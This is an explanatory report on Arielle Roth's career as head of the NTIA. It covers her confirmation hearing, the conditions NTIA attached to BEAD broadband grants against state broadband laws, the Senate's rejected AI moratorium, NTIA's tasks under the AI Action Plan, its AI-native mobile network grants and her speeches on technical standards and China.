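# Arielle Roth and the NTIA on federal AI policy and state AI laws

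## Arielle Roth's career and the powers of the NTIA

Arielle Roth is a telecommunications lawyer who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications policy, manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, and awards broadband grants. It does not regulate AI companies, but an executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to use part of the funding for an NTIA grant program as leverage against state AI laws. That program, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), offers states $42.45 billion. About $20 billion was still on hold on 30 June 2026, when Roth told a House subcommittee to expect new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

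### Career before NTIA

Roth has spent nearly all of her career in communications law. According to the biographical form in *Nomination of Arielle Roth* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's published record of her confirmation hearing, she earned a law degree from McGill University in Montreal and then became a legal fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, in July 2015. She worked there with Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates commercial communications networks. In much of what she published at Hudson, Roth accused the FCC of exceeding its legal powers. She wrote against its net neutrality rules and its proposed privacy rules for broadband companies.

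In August 2016, Roth and Furchtgott-Roth published an article whose title credits a federal appeals court with protecting "federalism", the division of power between Washington and the states, from an "overreaching" FCC. The article has some bearing on the later dispute over state AI laws, but it is weak evidence of Roth's position. A person can object to an agency stretching its powers and still want Congress to override state law by statute, and the article appeared nearly a decade before the AI dispute.

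Roth moved to the FCC in September 2017, starting in the bureau that handles wired networks. From September 2018 to January 2021 she was an adviser to Commissioner Michael O'Rielly, a Republican. In 2021 she spent about four months on loan to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then became legislative counsel to Senator Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican. From January 2023 she was telecommunications policy director for Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NTIA and later took up her nomination.

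As Cruz's policy director, Roth publicly criticized the Biden administration's handling of BEAD. At a Federalist Society panel in June 2024, she said NTIA had attached "extra-legal requirements" and "a woke social agenda" to the program. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, later asked her in writing which requirements she meant. Roth named none and replied that she had been speaking in her role for Cruz and reflecting his views, which makes her remarks from those years weaker evidence of her own opinions. But she did not disown the criticism, and she promised several senators that she would cut "red tape and unnecessary bureaucracy".

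### The confirmation hearing

President Trump nominated Roth on 3 February 2025, and the committee held her hearing on 27 March. In her opening statement, she spoke about bringing broadband to places that still lacked it, making good use of the radio spectrum without harming national security, and protecting children from online threats and excessive screen time. She also said she wanted international standards bodies to reach decisions that reflect American interests, but she did not mention AI.

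Democrats spent much of their time on the risk of delay to BEAD. Earlier that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced a "rigorous review" of the program while many states were choosing the companies that would build their networks. NTIA had already approved the plans of Delaware, Louisiana and Nevada. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked whether Roth would oppose changes that forced states to restart selecting providers, and she declined to commit. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada wrote that new rules and rebidding would delay her state by at least 15 to 18 more months, and asked whether scrapping finished work would be fast or efficient. Roth conceded that it "seemingly would not be", but defended a "short-term delay" to correct what she called the previous administration's missteps. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, was also concerned about delay and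 asked whether July was a reasonable deadline for the review, but Roth did not give a date.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted a promise that states would keep the sums NTIA had allocated to them in 2023. She asked in writing 56 times, once for each recipient, giving the amount to the cent. Roth answered each time that she would work to release the funds "consistent with NTIA's statutory authority". Elsewhere she went further, writing that she supported "using every dollar allocated in the BEAD program" to connect Americans. Neither answer committed her to pay out money a state had left after construction. Peters came closest to that issue when he asked whether states would have the broadest possible flexibility to use BEAD money for purposes other than construction. Roth agreed that states should have what they need to bring broadband to residents quickly,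 and added that she would abide by the law.

The other large dispute concerned Elon Musk, who was then advising the White House while his company SpaceX sold home internet service through its Starlink satellites. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts feared that the administration would drop BEAD's preference for fiber-optic cable and turn the program into a subsidy for Starlink. He expected it to justify the change as technology neutrality, the policy of setting performance requirements without preferring one technology. Markey argued that satellite service may be cheaper to deploy in some places but costs far more in the long run, and he cited one state official's finding that fiber would save households $15,600 over 30 years. Roth answered that she would run BEAD for the public, not for any individual or company. She said that Congress had written the law to be neutral and that neutrality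 "goes both ways", meaning that neither fiber nor any rival should be the only option.

Part of this disagreement was about the wording of the statute. Cruz read out a definition that calls for "technologically neutral" projects, but Cantwell pointed out afterwards that it belongs to a separate program for tribal lands. BEAD's own section directs states to favor "priority broadband projects", whose networks can "easily scale speeds over time" and support 5G and later wireless technologies. Fiber clearly fits that description, but it was an open question whether satellites do. Roth accepted Cantwell's point about the tribal program but maintained that BEAD's criteria are similarly neutral. She left the satellite question to NTIA's engineers and lawyers.

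Cantwell cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the administration's proposed tariffs could cost the technology and telecommunications sectors $126 billion, which would reduce how much network each grant dollar could build. Roth replied that she was not being considered for a trade post and was in no position to speculate.

### Questions about AI

AI came up only briefly at the hearing. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how NTIA could help with the growth of AI and data centers and their energy use. Roth said the United States must not cede leadership in AI to its adversaries, and that wider access to spectrum would help because AI will increase demand on networks.

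Markey followed up with ten written questions on AI and algorithmic discrimination. In her fullest reply, Roth wrote that AI could bring consumers "tremendous benefits" but "also comes with risks", and that she would work to ensure that the country leads the world in it. Asked whether biased and discriminatory AI is a problem, she answered only "Yes". She had not yet studied two NTIA reports from the Biden years, one on open-source AI and one on accountability for AI systems. Markey also asked whether a company must test its algorithms for discrimination before deployment and whether it must keep monitoring them afterwards. Roth answered both questions by writing that she had not previously "delved into" the issue.

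Rosen and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware also mentioned AI in written questions, Rosen about digital skills training and Blunt Rochester about network security. No senator asked about state AI laws, and Roth did not raise them. One reason is that the proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws came later that spring.

The committee advanced the nomination 15 to 13 on 9 April, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce advances NTIA nominee Arielle Roth* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Confirms Roth to Lead NTIA* (2025) reports that the full Senate confirmed Roth 52 to 42 on 23 July 2025, with every Republican present voting in favor. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat to support her, both in committee and on the floor, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Confirms Roth as NTIA Head* (2025). Roth took the oath of office on 30 July, according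 to her official NTIA biography, *Arielle Roth*.

### What NTIA can and cannot do

An executive order established NTIA in 1978, and Congress later wrote its functions into law, as NTIA's *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration* explains. Nearly all of the many functions listed in the U.S. Code concern telecommunications. NTIA is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications policy. It assigns frequencies to the federal government's own radio stations, while the FCC licenses and auctions spectrum for everyone else. It also presents the executive branch's views to the FCC and coordinates federal telecommunications aid to state and local governments.

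The listed power closest to AI is to study "the convergence of computer and communications technology" and make recommendations about it. The list is not exhaustive, and NTIA has published reports on AI, but its recommendations are not binding. A companion section of the U.S. Code lets NTIA issue regulations only as needed for its assigned functions and leaves the FCC's existing powers with the FCC. Neither section empowers NTIA to license AI models, fine their developers or strike down a state law. Roth described similar limits in the Senate Commerce Committee record. She wrote in an answer on cybersecurity that NTIA "does not have regulatory authority" and told Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey that it has no regulatory role on privacy.

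NTIA therefore has two main ways to affect state AI laws. It can advise the president, who can ask Congress for a statute, and it can set terms for the grants it controls.

### How BEAD works

Congress created BEAD in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021. The program's rules, in the U.S. Code under *Grants for broadband deployment*, divide the money among states by formula. Each state starts with $100 million. The rest depends on unserved locations, meaning those without reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. A tenth of the whole appropriation, about $4.2 billion, is divided according to each state's share of the country's unserved locations in high-cost areas, such as remote or thinly populated ones, and the remainder according to its share of all unserved locations. Texas was allocated $3.3 billion and Delaware $108 million,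 barely above the minimum.

The counts come from FCC maps, and the program's pace still depends on them. Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Focused on Making New BEAD Round as Accurate as possible* that in October 2026 NTIA was waiting for new maps before another BEAD round.

To receive its allocation, a state must file an initial proposal and then a final one, and the head of NTIA decides whether to approve each. For either to be approved, the statute requires that the planned spending fall within the permitted uses, be "in the public interest" and serve the purposes of the act. Approval of the initial proposal releases at least 20 percent of the allocation, and approval of the final proposal releases the rest.

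States must put construction first, awarding grants to internet providers to reach unserved locations, then underserved ones (below 100 megabits per second for downloads or 20 for uploads), then institutions such as schools, libraries and clinics. Outside high-cost areas, at least a quarter of the project cost must normally come from other sources. States may also pay for mapping and planning, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, programs that help people get online, including affordable devices, and any other use that the head of NTIA finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program". The money left after a state has paid for its construction projects, called non-deployment funds, can go to these other purposes. These funds are at stake in the December 2025 order.

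Other clauses affect how freely NTIA can withhold that money. If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must redistribute the unused part to other states with approved final proposals, so Congress evidently meant the money to stay in the program. The statute also bars NTIA from using BEAD to regulate broadband prices. But it makes NTIA's decisions unusually hard to challenge. Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, can review them, and it must uphold them unless it finds corruption, bias or serious misconduct. BEAD decisions are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law challengers ordinarily use to attack an agency's decision as arbitrary. A state could still argue that a condition unrelated to broadband is not a decision under the BEAD statute.

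### Preemption and funding conditions

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A funding condition is a requirement that a state must meet to receive federal money. Suppose a state requires employers to test their hiring software for racial bias. If Congress preempted that law, employers could ignore it and the state could no longer enforce it. If NTIA instead offered the state $300 million on condition that it stop enforcing the law, the state could refuse the money and keep enforcing the law.

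The statutes that define NTIA's functions give it no power to preempt state AI laws. Whether it can make BEAD grants conditional on a state's AI laws depends on how broadly a court would let it interpret the approval tests, especially the "public interest" and the purposes of the act, which is about broadband.

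## Conditions on broadband money in 2025

In 2025, Republican officials tried to use BEAD money to influence state law. NTIA made it a condition of BEAD grants that states stop enforcing some of their broadband laws against the companies that win the money. That condition is in force, although California disputes it. In Congress, Senator Cruz proposed adding $500 million to the program for states that would stop enforcing their AI laws, but the Senate removed the proposal.

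### The restructuring notice of June 2025

NTIA rewrote BEAD's rules on 6 June 2025, almost eight weeks before Roth took office, while she was still working for Cruz. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Adam Cassady, then NTIA's acting head, presented the changes in NTIA's *Trump Administration Announces the Benefit of the Bargain BEAD Program* (2025). Broadband Breakfast noted that the new rules met many of Roth's earlier complaints about the program, and NTIA cited two letters that Cruz had sent in 2024 as evidence that the old rules were unpopular. Roth did not issue the notice, but she may have had some influence on it through her work for Cruz.

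NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* removed requirements that the agency had set under President Biden in 2022. It opened "priority broadband projects," previously limited to all-fiber networks, to any technology that could deliver 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads, respond within 100 milliseconds, and meet the statute's test of being easy to speed up later. It also dropped rules on labor standards, climate risks, data caps and consultation with local groups.

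The BEAD statute requires every company that wins a grant to offer at least one low-cost plan. The Biden-era NTIA had suggested dollar amounts and told states to set a rate. The new notice also barred states from setting a rate and let each company propose its own. NTIA cited the clause that bars it from using BEAD to regulate broadband prices, which Roth later relied on for a much broader purpose.

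States had to cancel their provisional awards, hold at least one more round of bidding, and submit a new final proposal within 90 days. NTIA also withdrew the approvals it had given. In the new round, called the Benefit of the Bargain, states still had to put priority projects first unless the cost was excessive, but among competing bids they had to choose the one that cost BEAD least. They could weigh other factors only for bids within 15 percent of the lowest. If the lowest bid for an area was $4,000 per location, a state could consider a $4,400 bid from a company that promised to build sooner or offered a faster network. It could not choose a $5,000 bid on those grounds. NTIA also reserved the right to reject any project it found too expensive, and pointed to Nevada, whose earlier plan included 24 areas costing at least $100,000 per location.

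In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice counted as a rule and that NTIA should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The decision is printed in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter* (2025). The office did not consider whether the changes were lawful under the BEAD statute, and NTIA kept approving plans made under the notice. It had approved all 56 plans by August 2026, according to Fierce Network's *NTIA signs off on Illinois BEAD final proposal*.

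### Where the $21 billion came from

Because each state's allocation was fixed, a cheaper construction plan left more money unspent. New York's allocation was $664.6 million. Its new plan needs $287.2 million from BEAD to reach 52,982 locations, which leaves $377.4 million, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026). In Illinois, about $169 million remains from an allocation of slightly more than $1 billion, Fierce Network reported. Nationally, about $21 billion remains.

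NTIA credits the whole sum to the Benefit of the Bargain reforms, as it did when it released *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth* (2026). That probably gives the reforms too much credit, because the figure is total allocations minus construction costs, and some of that money might have been left over under the old rules too.

Planned spending fell partly because bids were cheaper and partly because the notice told states to remove locations that already had adequate service, including some wireless service over unlicensed airwaves. California's plan also shrank during NTIA's review, from 338,564 locations and $1.58 billion in December 2025 to 270,571 locations and $1.42 billion in the approved version, according to Fierce Network. The cost per location rose from about $4,700 to $5,200, so the whole reduction in spending came from serving fewer places.

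Roth's involvement began with these reviews. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Hudson Institute* (October 2025), she said that NTIA was strictly enforcing the share of costs that companies must pay themselves and rejecting some unusually expensive projects. She put the savings so far at $18 billion. The June notice had suspended all non-construction spending. Roth said permitting reform was one use NTIA was considering for the money, but that it had made no final decision.

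### Roth's argument at the Hudson Institute

The speech, given on 28 October, was mainly about preventing defaults, in which a company fails to build or run the network it has promised. Roth began with the effect of subsidies on innovation, arguing that when the government spends too much on a single technology, it crowds out private investment and slows research. Her example was satellite internet, which had gone from download speeds of 100 megabits per second to demonstrations of a gigabit, ten times as fast. This argument supports choosing the cheapest technology that meets the requirements, but it does little to justify limits on state law. To justify those limits, Roth cited the risk of default.

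Rural networks are expensive, and companies can finance them only if costs and revenues are predictable. Roth argued that state rate regulation raises operating costs and scares off investors. She said the same of state net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging for priority. She called these rules a form of rate regulation and said differences between states add to compliance costs.

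Roth then extended the argument to areas that BEAD does not fund. Suppose a company wins BEAD money for one rural county and already serves a city elsewhere in the state. If state rules make the city business less profitable, the company may shift resources to it from the rural project, and the rural project may fail. Roth concluded that any state receiving BEAD funds must exempt BEAD providers "throughout their state footprint" from price regulation and net neutrality rules.

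Net neutrality or price rules could cause subsidized providers to default, but Roth gave no evidence of how often this happens. The one program whose failures she described, the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, ran into slow permits and long waits for access to utility poles. That history supports her demand in the same speech that states speed up permits, but it does not show that net neutrality or price rules cause defaults. The remedy also reaches far beyond the subsidy, since a company with a small rural grant could gain an exemption covering millions of city customers.

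### The condition in writing and the legal objections

NTIA (2025) added the condition to BEAD's general grant terms on 18 November, as section 50. The written version is broader than the one Roth had described. It also protects a grant winner's affiliates, and it lasts until ten years after the year the grant closes, while Roth had mentioned only the period of the company's BEAD project. For a grant that closes in 2027, the exemption runs to the end of 2037. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, put the total at 14 years for California. States must also copy the promise into every contract with a provider, so the provider can invoke it if the state tries to enforce its law.

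NTIA offered two legal grounds. One is its power to issue guidance so that projects proceed in a "timely and effective manner". To connect state laws with that goal, the agency cited research linking net neutrality rules to lower fiber investment in developed countries, and regulation in general to higher operating costs. It cited no research on defaults. The other is the clause on rates. Because the clause bars NTIA from regulating rates, the agency reasoned that Congress could not have wanted states to regulate them.

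The second ground is weak, because the clause limits NTIA and does not mention the states. In June, NTIA had used the clause to undo its own earlier instructions on prices, which fits the wording much better. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, also doubted the first ground. She said in Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*, published by an advocacy group for local and affordable internet service, that NTIA has considerable discretion over grant terms but needs legal authority for each one. She saw no such authority here, particularly for service outside BEAD areas.

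Weiner added that two federal appeals courts had confirmed the states' power to regulate broadband when no federal law preempts them. Those rulings are of limited help to the states here, because Section 50 is a funding condition, which a state can refuse. It is harder to say whether Congress gave NTIA the power to ask for this promise. Weiner acknowledged that few states may be willing to test that in court, because so much money is at stake and the program has already suffered long delays.

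Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, told Community Networks that it was hard to understand adding "non-statutory requirements" after criticizing the Biden administration for doing the same. Roth had made that criticism in 2024. She described her own condition as "consistent with the law", so whether she was inconsistent depends largely on whether NTIA's reading of the statute is correct.

### New York and California

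New York's Affordable Broadband Act requires providers to offer low-income households 25 megabits per second for $15 a month or 200 for $20, according to Telecompetitor. The law survived a court challenge, and the Supreme Court twice declined to intervene. In April 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul promoted it alongside the state's BEAD projects. Days later, NTIA appears to have begun circulating a memo to grant winners, according to Drew Garner of the Benton Institute, a broadband policy group, in Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*.

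In that memo, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), NTIA told companies not to sign contracts that omit or reword section 50, and to report any state that tried to change it or leave it out. The timing suggests that New York prompted the memo, but NTIA did not name a state in it. New York still has its law, and the condition does not protect providers that have no BEAD grant and no affiliate with one. NTIA's position is that the state has promised not to enforce the price limits against the companies the condition does protect.

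In California, the pressure began before Roth arrived. A member of the state assembly said that NTIA officials told her in June 2025 that her affordable broadband bill would put the state's $1.86 billion allocation at risk, Community Networks reported. She withdrew the bill. NTIA approved the state's construction plan in July 2026, and consumer advocates then urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse the $1.4 billion it would bring. Public Knowledge, a group that supports net neutrality, estimated that the conditions could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Even as an upper estimate from an opponent of the conditions, this figure shows why refusing the grant was a serious option.

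California tried to accept the money without the restriction. On 2 November 2026 John Reynolds, president of the California Public Utilities Commission, wrote to NTIA that taking the award did not mean the commission agreed to ignore its legal duties. He pointed out that the commission cannot bind other state agencies, and that California's net neutrality law makes any waiver of its protections "unenforceable and void", as Community Networks' *California Tells NTIA* reports. The commission would sign contracts with providers only if it could resolve its disagreements with NTIA. The state also wants to keep its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require certain companies to offer basic phone service to everyone in their territory, according to Neenan (2026), *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

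NTIA replied that the award terms are "the entire agreement", according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who follows net neutrality, similarly thought that California's letter preserves the state's legal arguments but does not change the terms. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, also found that the administration was giving the state's concerns little weight.

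The next conflict is therefore over the contracts with providers. If the commission signs them with NTIA's wording, providers gain a promise they can use against the state. If it refuses, California cannot give the $1.4 billion it has accepted to anyone who would build a network.

### Disputes over cost and satellite service

Critics of the restructuring also doubt that the cheapest bid is the best value. Senator Markey had argued at Roth's confirmation hearing that satellite service costs less to set up but more over several decades. Under the new rules, satellites will serve 24 percent of BEAD locations. The government keeps a ten-year financial interest in equipment bought with other grants, but none in satellite equipment.

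Roth defended the results in her June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement of Arielle Roth* (2026). She said that about 62 percent of nearly 4 million locations would get fiber, and that the average cost to BEAD was $4,765 per location. Companies had committed nearly $12 billion of their own money, about 40 percent of total costs, compared with the 25 percent the statute requires. She also described one of the program's first connections, in Ogallala, Nebraska, where a wireless company had connected customers within months of approval, although Congress had allowed four years.

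These figures contradict the charge that BEAD has abandoned fiber and show that the government is paying less up front, but they do not cover the long-term costs that Markey raised.

Companies may also give up their awards. In the Hudson speech, Roth announced that winners, who had already bid, must promise not to take further federal subsidies for their BEAD projects. Levin said that if he had proposed such a late change in an FCC spectrum auction, he would have been "laughed out of the room". CBAN, a broadband group, objected that serving a ranch 50 miles from the nearest town "isn't about 'dependency'" but economic reality, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA: BEAD Winners Can Continue to Receive Opex Subsidies for Existing Networks*.

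Roth answered that a company counting on future subsidies is more likely to default, so NTIA should give its area to another provider before construction starts. NTIA can do that only where another provider will serve the area at a price NTIA accepts. The final terms are somewhat milder than the speech, because companies may keep subsidies that the government had committed before they signed their BEAD contracts.

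### The AI moratorium

In June 2025, four months before Roth's speech, Congress had considered using BEAD against state AI laws. In May, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws as part of a large budget bill. Cruz's Senate version made the moratorium a condition of funding.

Cruz explained the text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. NTIA would receive $500 million, equal to 1.2 percent of BEAD's $42.45 billion, to help states deploy AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. It would use $25 million of that to negotiate bulk discounts. A state that took a share would have to buy on those terms or equally good ones and, for ten years, stop enforcing its restrictions on AI and automated decision systems. Cruz argued that conflicting state laws would help China overtake the United States, and that no single state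 should set AI rules for the whole country. He called the pause voluntary because a state that declined the new money would not have to meet either condition.

Senator Cantwell disagreed. The text would have amended BEAD's own statute, so she argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could reach the entire $42.45 billion. She pointed first to a freeze on spending. States could not commit funds under "this section" to internet providers until they certified that they would comply with the AI pause, and she read "this section" as the whole BEAD statute. NTIA had assigned money to the states, but no state had yet committed any to providers, and the restructuring notice had just made states restart bidding. On her reading, a state that wanted none of the new $500 million would still have to stop enforcing its AI laws before it could pay for any broadband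 project.

Cantwell was also concerned about de-obligation, in which the government cancels its legal commitment to pay out a grant. She used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. She said NTIA could cancel Utah's allocation and offer it again with the AI conditions attached. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had agreed to the pause.

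Cruz's summary did not address the freeze or de-obligation, so Cantwell gave the more detailed account of the text. But part of the danger she described would have arisen only if NTIA's head chose to use the agency's new power. She also acknowledged the counterargument that the pause would be optional for a state whose money NTIA had obligated before the bill became law.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the margin does not show how many senators opposed federal limits on state AI laws.

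Roth was awaiting confirmation at the time. Fierce Network still described her as Cruz's policy director in late July, so she was probably on his staff when the text appeared. Her field was telecommunications and the proposal used a telecommunications grant program, so she could plausibly have worked on it. But neither Cruz's summary nor Cantwell's reply mentions her, and working for Cruz is not evidence that she wrote the provision or agreed with it.

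## NTIA's AI work and Roth's speeches on technology and China

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. The Senate confirmed Roth the same day, so she was not yet running NTIA when the White House wrote the plan. The administration kept the idea of using federal money to discourage state AI laws, but it did not give that job to NTIA, which got two much smaller tasks.

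### The AI Action Plan

*2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by the policy database AGORA, names NTIA twice. NTIA is supposed to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It is also supposed to meet with industry and other agencies to identify supply-chain problems for American makers of robots and drones. The administration gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to a different Commerce agency, the job of testing the most powerful models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

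The administration wrote that "AI-related Federal funding" should not go to states whose burdensome AI rules would waste it, but also that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. It told the White House budget office to work with agencies that run AI-related discretionary programs so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The FCC was to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its duties.

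This is narrower than Cruz's proposal because it ties the penalty to the grant's purpose. If a state received federal money to use AI in its hospitals and then banned most medical AI, the grant would achieve little, so withholding it would make some sense. BEAD, a formula program for broadband, is much harder to fit into this policy because a state law on hiring software does not make a fiber line less useful.

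### Robots, drones and open models

Roth said in February 2026 that NTIA was working on both tasks, according to Brookings' *A Conversation with NTIA Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth* (2026). NTIA has made more visible progress on robotics. It invited makers of factory robots and humanoids to a meeting on 10 March, as the Commerce Department looked for ways to counter Chinese competition, according to Semafor's *US government to meet with robot makers as China competition intensifies*. The House Science Committee (2026) noted that 100 people from more than 60 organizations attended.

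In its June summary of the meeting, NTIA (2026) reported that participants wanted tax and procurement incentives, more engineers, and better coordinated federal policy. They also said that some key components were scarce and that the industry relied on foreign suppliers. NTIA did not name the components or recommend any policy. The agency promised a similar meeting on drones later in 2026.

NTIA does not appear to have published anything on the open-model task. Access to these models is still in dispute. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported in December that the Business Software Alliance was defending them partly because they lower the cost of AI.

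Under President Biden, NTIA studied whether AI needed more oversight, while its tasks under the Action Plan are to promote adoption and manufacturing. In 2024 it published a report on accountability for AI systems and asked the public about the risks and benefits of open-weight models (NTIA, 2024). Its later report on those models was far more positive than Biden's executive order on AI, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*.

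AI does not seem to be at the top of Roth's agenda. In an interview at Brookings, Nicol Turner Lee asked Roth about her priorities and later about the legacy she hoped to leave. Both times Roth named BEAD, radio spectrum and children's screen time. AI came up only after about 40 minutes, when Turner Lee raised it. Roth then said that AI "kind of permeates all of our work", because network operators use AI to run their networks efficiently and AI companies need broadband to reach their customers.

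### Grants for AI-native mobile networks

NTIA's spending on AI goes mainly to grants for AI-native radio access networks (RANs). A RAN is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, including the antennas and the equipment that processes their signals. In February 2026 Roth announced that NTIA would use the last $50 million of an existing fund to develop an AI-native RAN that American companies could export. On 14 July NTIA (2026) opened the grant competition, with up to $53 million available. Applications closed on 9 September, and NTIA planned to begin making awards in the fall.

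Congress had given the fund about $1.5 billion in 2022 for a different purpose, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Announces $53 Million for AI-Native 6G Projects* (2026). Congress wanted to let mobile companies mix equipment from several makers, so that cheaper suppliers could compete with Chinese firms such as Huawei. NTIA cites the Action Plan as a reason for the new round, but none of the plan's recommended actions mentions 6G or radio access networks. The round is connected to the plan through its broader goal of exporting American AI technology.

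NTIA's *Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund Grant Program* (2026), which sets the rules for the competition, defines an AI-native network as one with AI "in its foundation, rather than as a feature added after deployment". Computers in the network would run the radio software, AI programs and other work at the same time. The AI could help the network carry more data over the same frequencies or use less electricity.

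NTIA also hopes mobile companies will earn money from these computers. For example, if a factory uses cameras to check its products for defects, a mobile company could charge it to analyze the video at a nearby cell site instead of a distant data center. NTIA wants approved outside developers to build such services, some of which would use data from the network.

Each winner can normally receive up to $25 million, so the fund could pay for only two projects of that size. Winners must cover at least half the cost and finish within 18 months. They must test a service in the field and collect data on whether it would make money. The lead applicant must be an American company without a foreign parent, but companies from most other countries may join as partners.

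It is still unclear whether the technology is worth the cost. De Looper (2026), in *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end*, reported in November that T-Mobile was planning another test but had not named a supplier or any targets. The cost of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, is one of the main things to watch. Ericsson, a Swedish equipment maker, offers a rival approach that adds AI software to radios already in use. According to de Looper (2026), in *Ericsson AI in RAN*, this approach needs no new hardware and increased the data the network carried by up to 15 percent in trials with T-Mobile.

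### Technology neutrality and AI

The day after NTIA opened the competition, Roth argued that governments should not pick winning technologies. In *The Lesson of 250 Years of American Communications* (2026), a speech at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, she listed inventions that experts had underestimated, including the telephone, FM radio and cell phones. She said AI would make such predictions even harder, because 6G networks will adapt as they run and nobody yet knows what people will use them for. She also repeated her Hudson Institute argument that favoring one technology draws private investment away from better ideas.

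Her history is selective. All her examples are technologies that succeeded, and she left out that the internet grew out of a Defense Department research network, a fact that suggests governments sometimes back the right technology.

The Fiber Broadband Association (2026), an industry group, replied the same day that fiber is "fundamentally different" because other communications technologies depend on it. Roth had partly conceded this, saying that fiber would keep supporting AI, cloud computing and wireless networks. The association's point is a good reason to run fiber to data centers and cell towers, but it does not show that every remote home needs it.

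NTIA's own grants are a bigger problem for Roth's argument. They fund only networks with AI built in from the start, and each applicant must show a service "uniquely enabled" by that design. Ericsson's software would probably not qualify, even if it delivered most of the benefit for less money. A neutral program would set a goal, such as carrying more data at a lower cost, and let both designs compete.

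Roth could reply that BEAD and the AI grants serve different purposes. BEAD pays companies to serve homes, so a preference for fiber would decide which service people get. The AI grants pay for experiments, and mobile companies can ignore the results and buy from Ericsson. Roth said the aim was to give companies the evidence to adopt AI-native RAN where it delivers value. The grants also total only about an eighth of 1 percent of BEAD's budget, and Congress had already limited the fund to open networks.

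This is a reasonable defense of funding some research, but Congress did not require the networks to be AI-native. NTIA chose that design partly because it expects American companies to be good at it, which is the kind of prediction Roth warned against.

### Free speech, technical standards and China

Roth also argues that the United States must lead in communications technology to protect free speech. She made this case most fully in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at The Media Institute* (2026), where she said that "whoever controls communications technology controls the boundaries of free expression". The Media Institute had just appointed Michael O'Rielly, her former boss at the FCC, as its president.

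She reasons that online speech depends on cables, data centers, wireless standards, satellites and, increasingly, the AI that manages networks. If authoritarian governments dominate the bodies that set rules for this infrastructure, she argues, they can build surveillance and censorship into it. Roth therefore wants more Americans at 3GPP, the partnership that writes technical standards for mobile networks. She attended one of its meetings in 2025 and concluded that if the United States stayed away, the standards would reflect other countries' priorities.

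Roth mostly wants to stop the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio spectrum, from expanding its role. Some member states want the ITU to regulate the internet, and Roth objects that many of its members do not accept free expression as a principle. In July 2026 she led the American delegation to two technology meetings in Geneva, where some governments wanted international bodies to regulate new technologies. She said afterwards that she welcomed voluntary cooperation on spectrum and standards but that "top-down global governance" could slow progress in AI and 6G. NTIA has been seeking support for its own approach to 6G, and *NTIA Rallies 20+ Allied Nations Around New 6G Security Initiative* (Bennet, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries have pledged to cooperate.

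Much of this was administration policy before Roth took office. The Action Plan criticized the ITU and other bodies for proposing burdensome AI rules, accused Chinese companies of trying to shape facial recognition standards, and told the State and Commerce Departments to oppose such efforts. The speeches are therefore better evidence of the administration's position than of any view particular to Roth.

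The link between American leadership and free speech is also weaker than Roth suggests. She said that the internet reflects American principles because Americans built it. Yet China censors it through the Great Firewall, which blocks independent media. Roth acknowledged that the internet's technical design does not guarantee freedom, and that freedom depends on how governments run the internet. American leadership in 6G standards would not stop a determined government from censoring its citizens.

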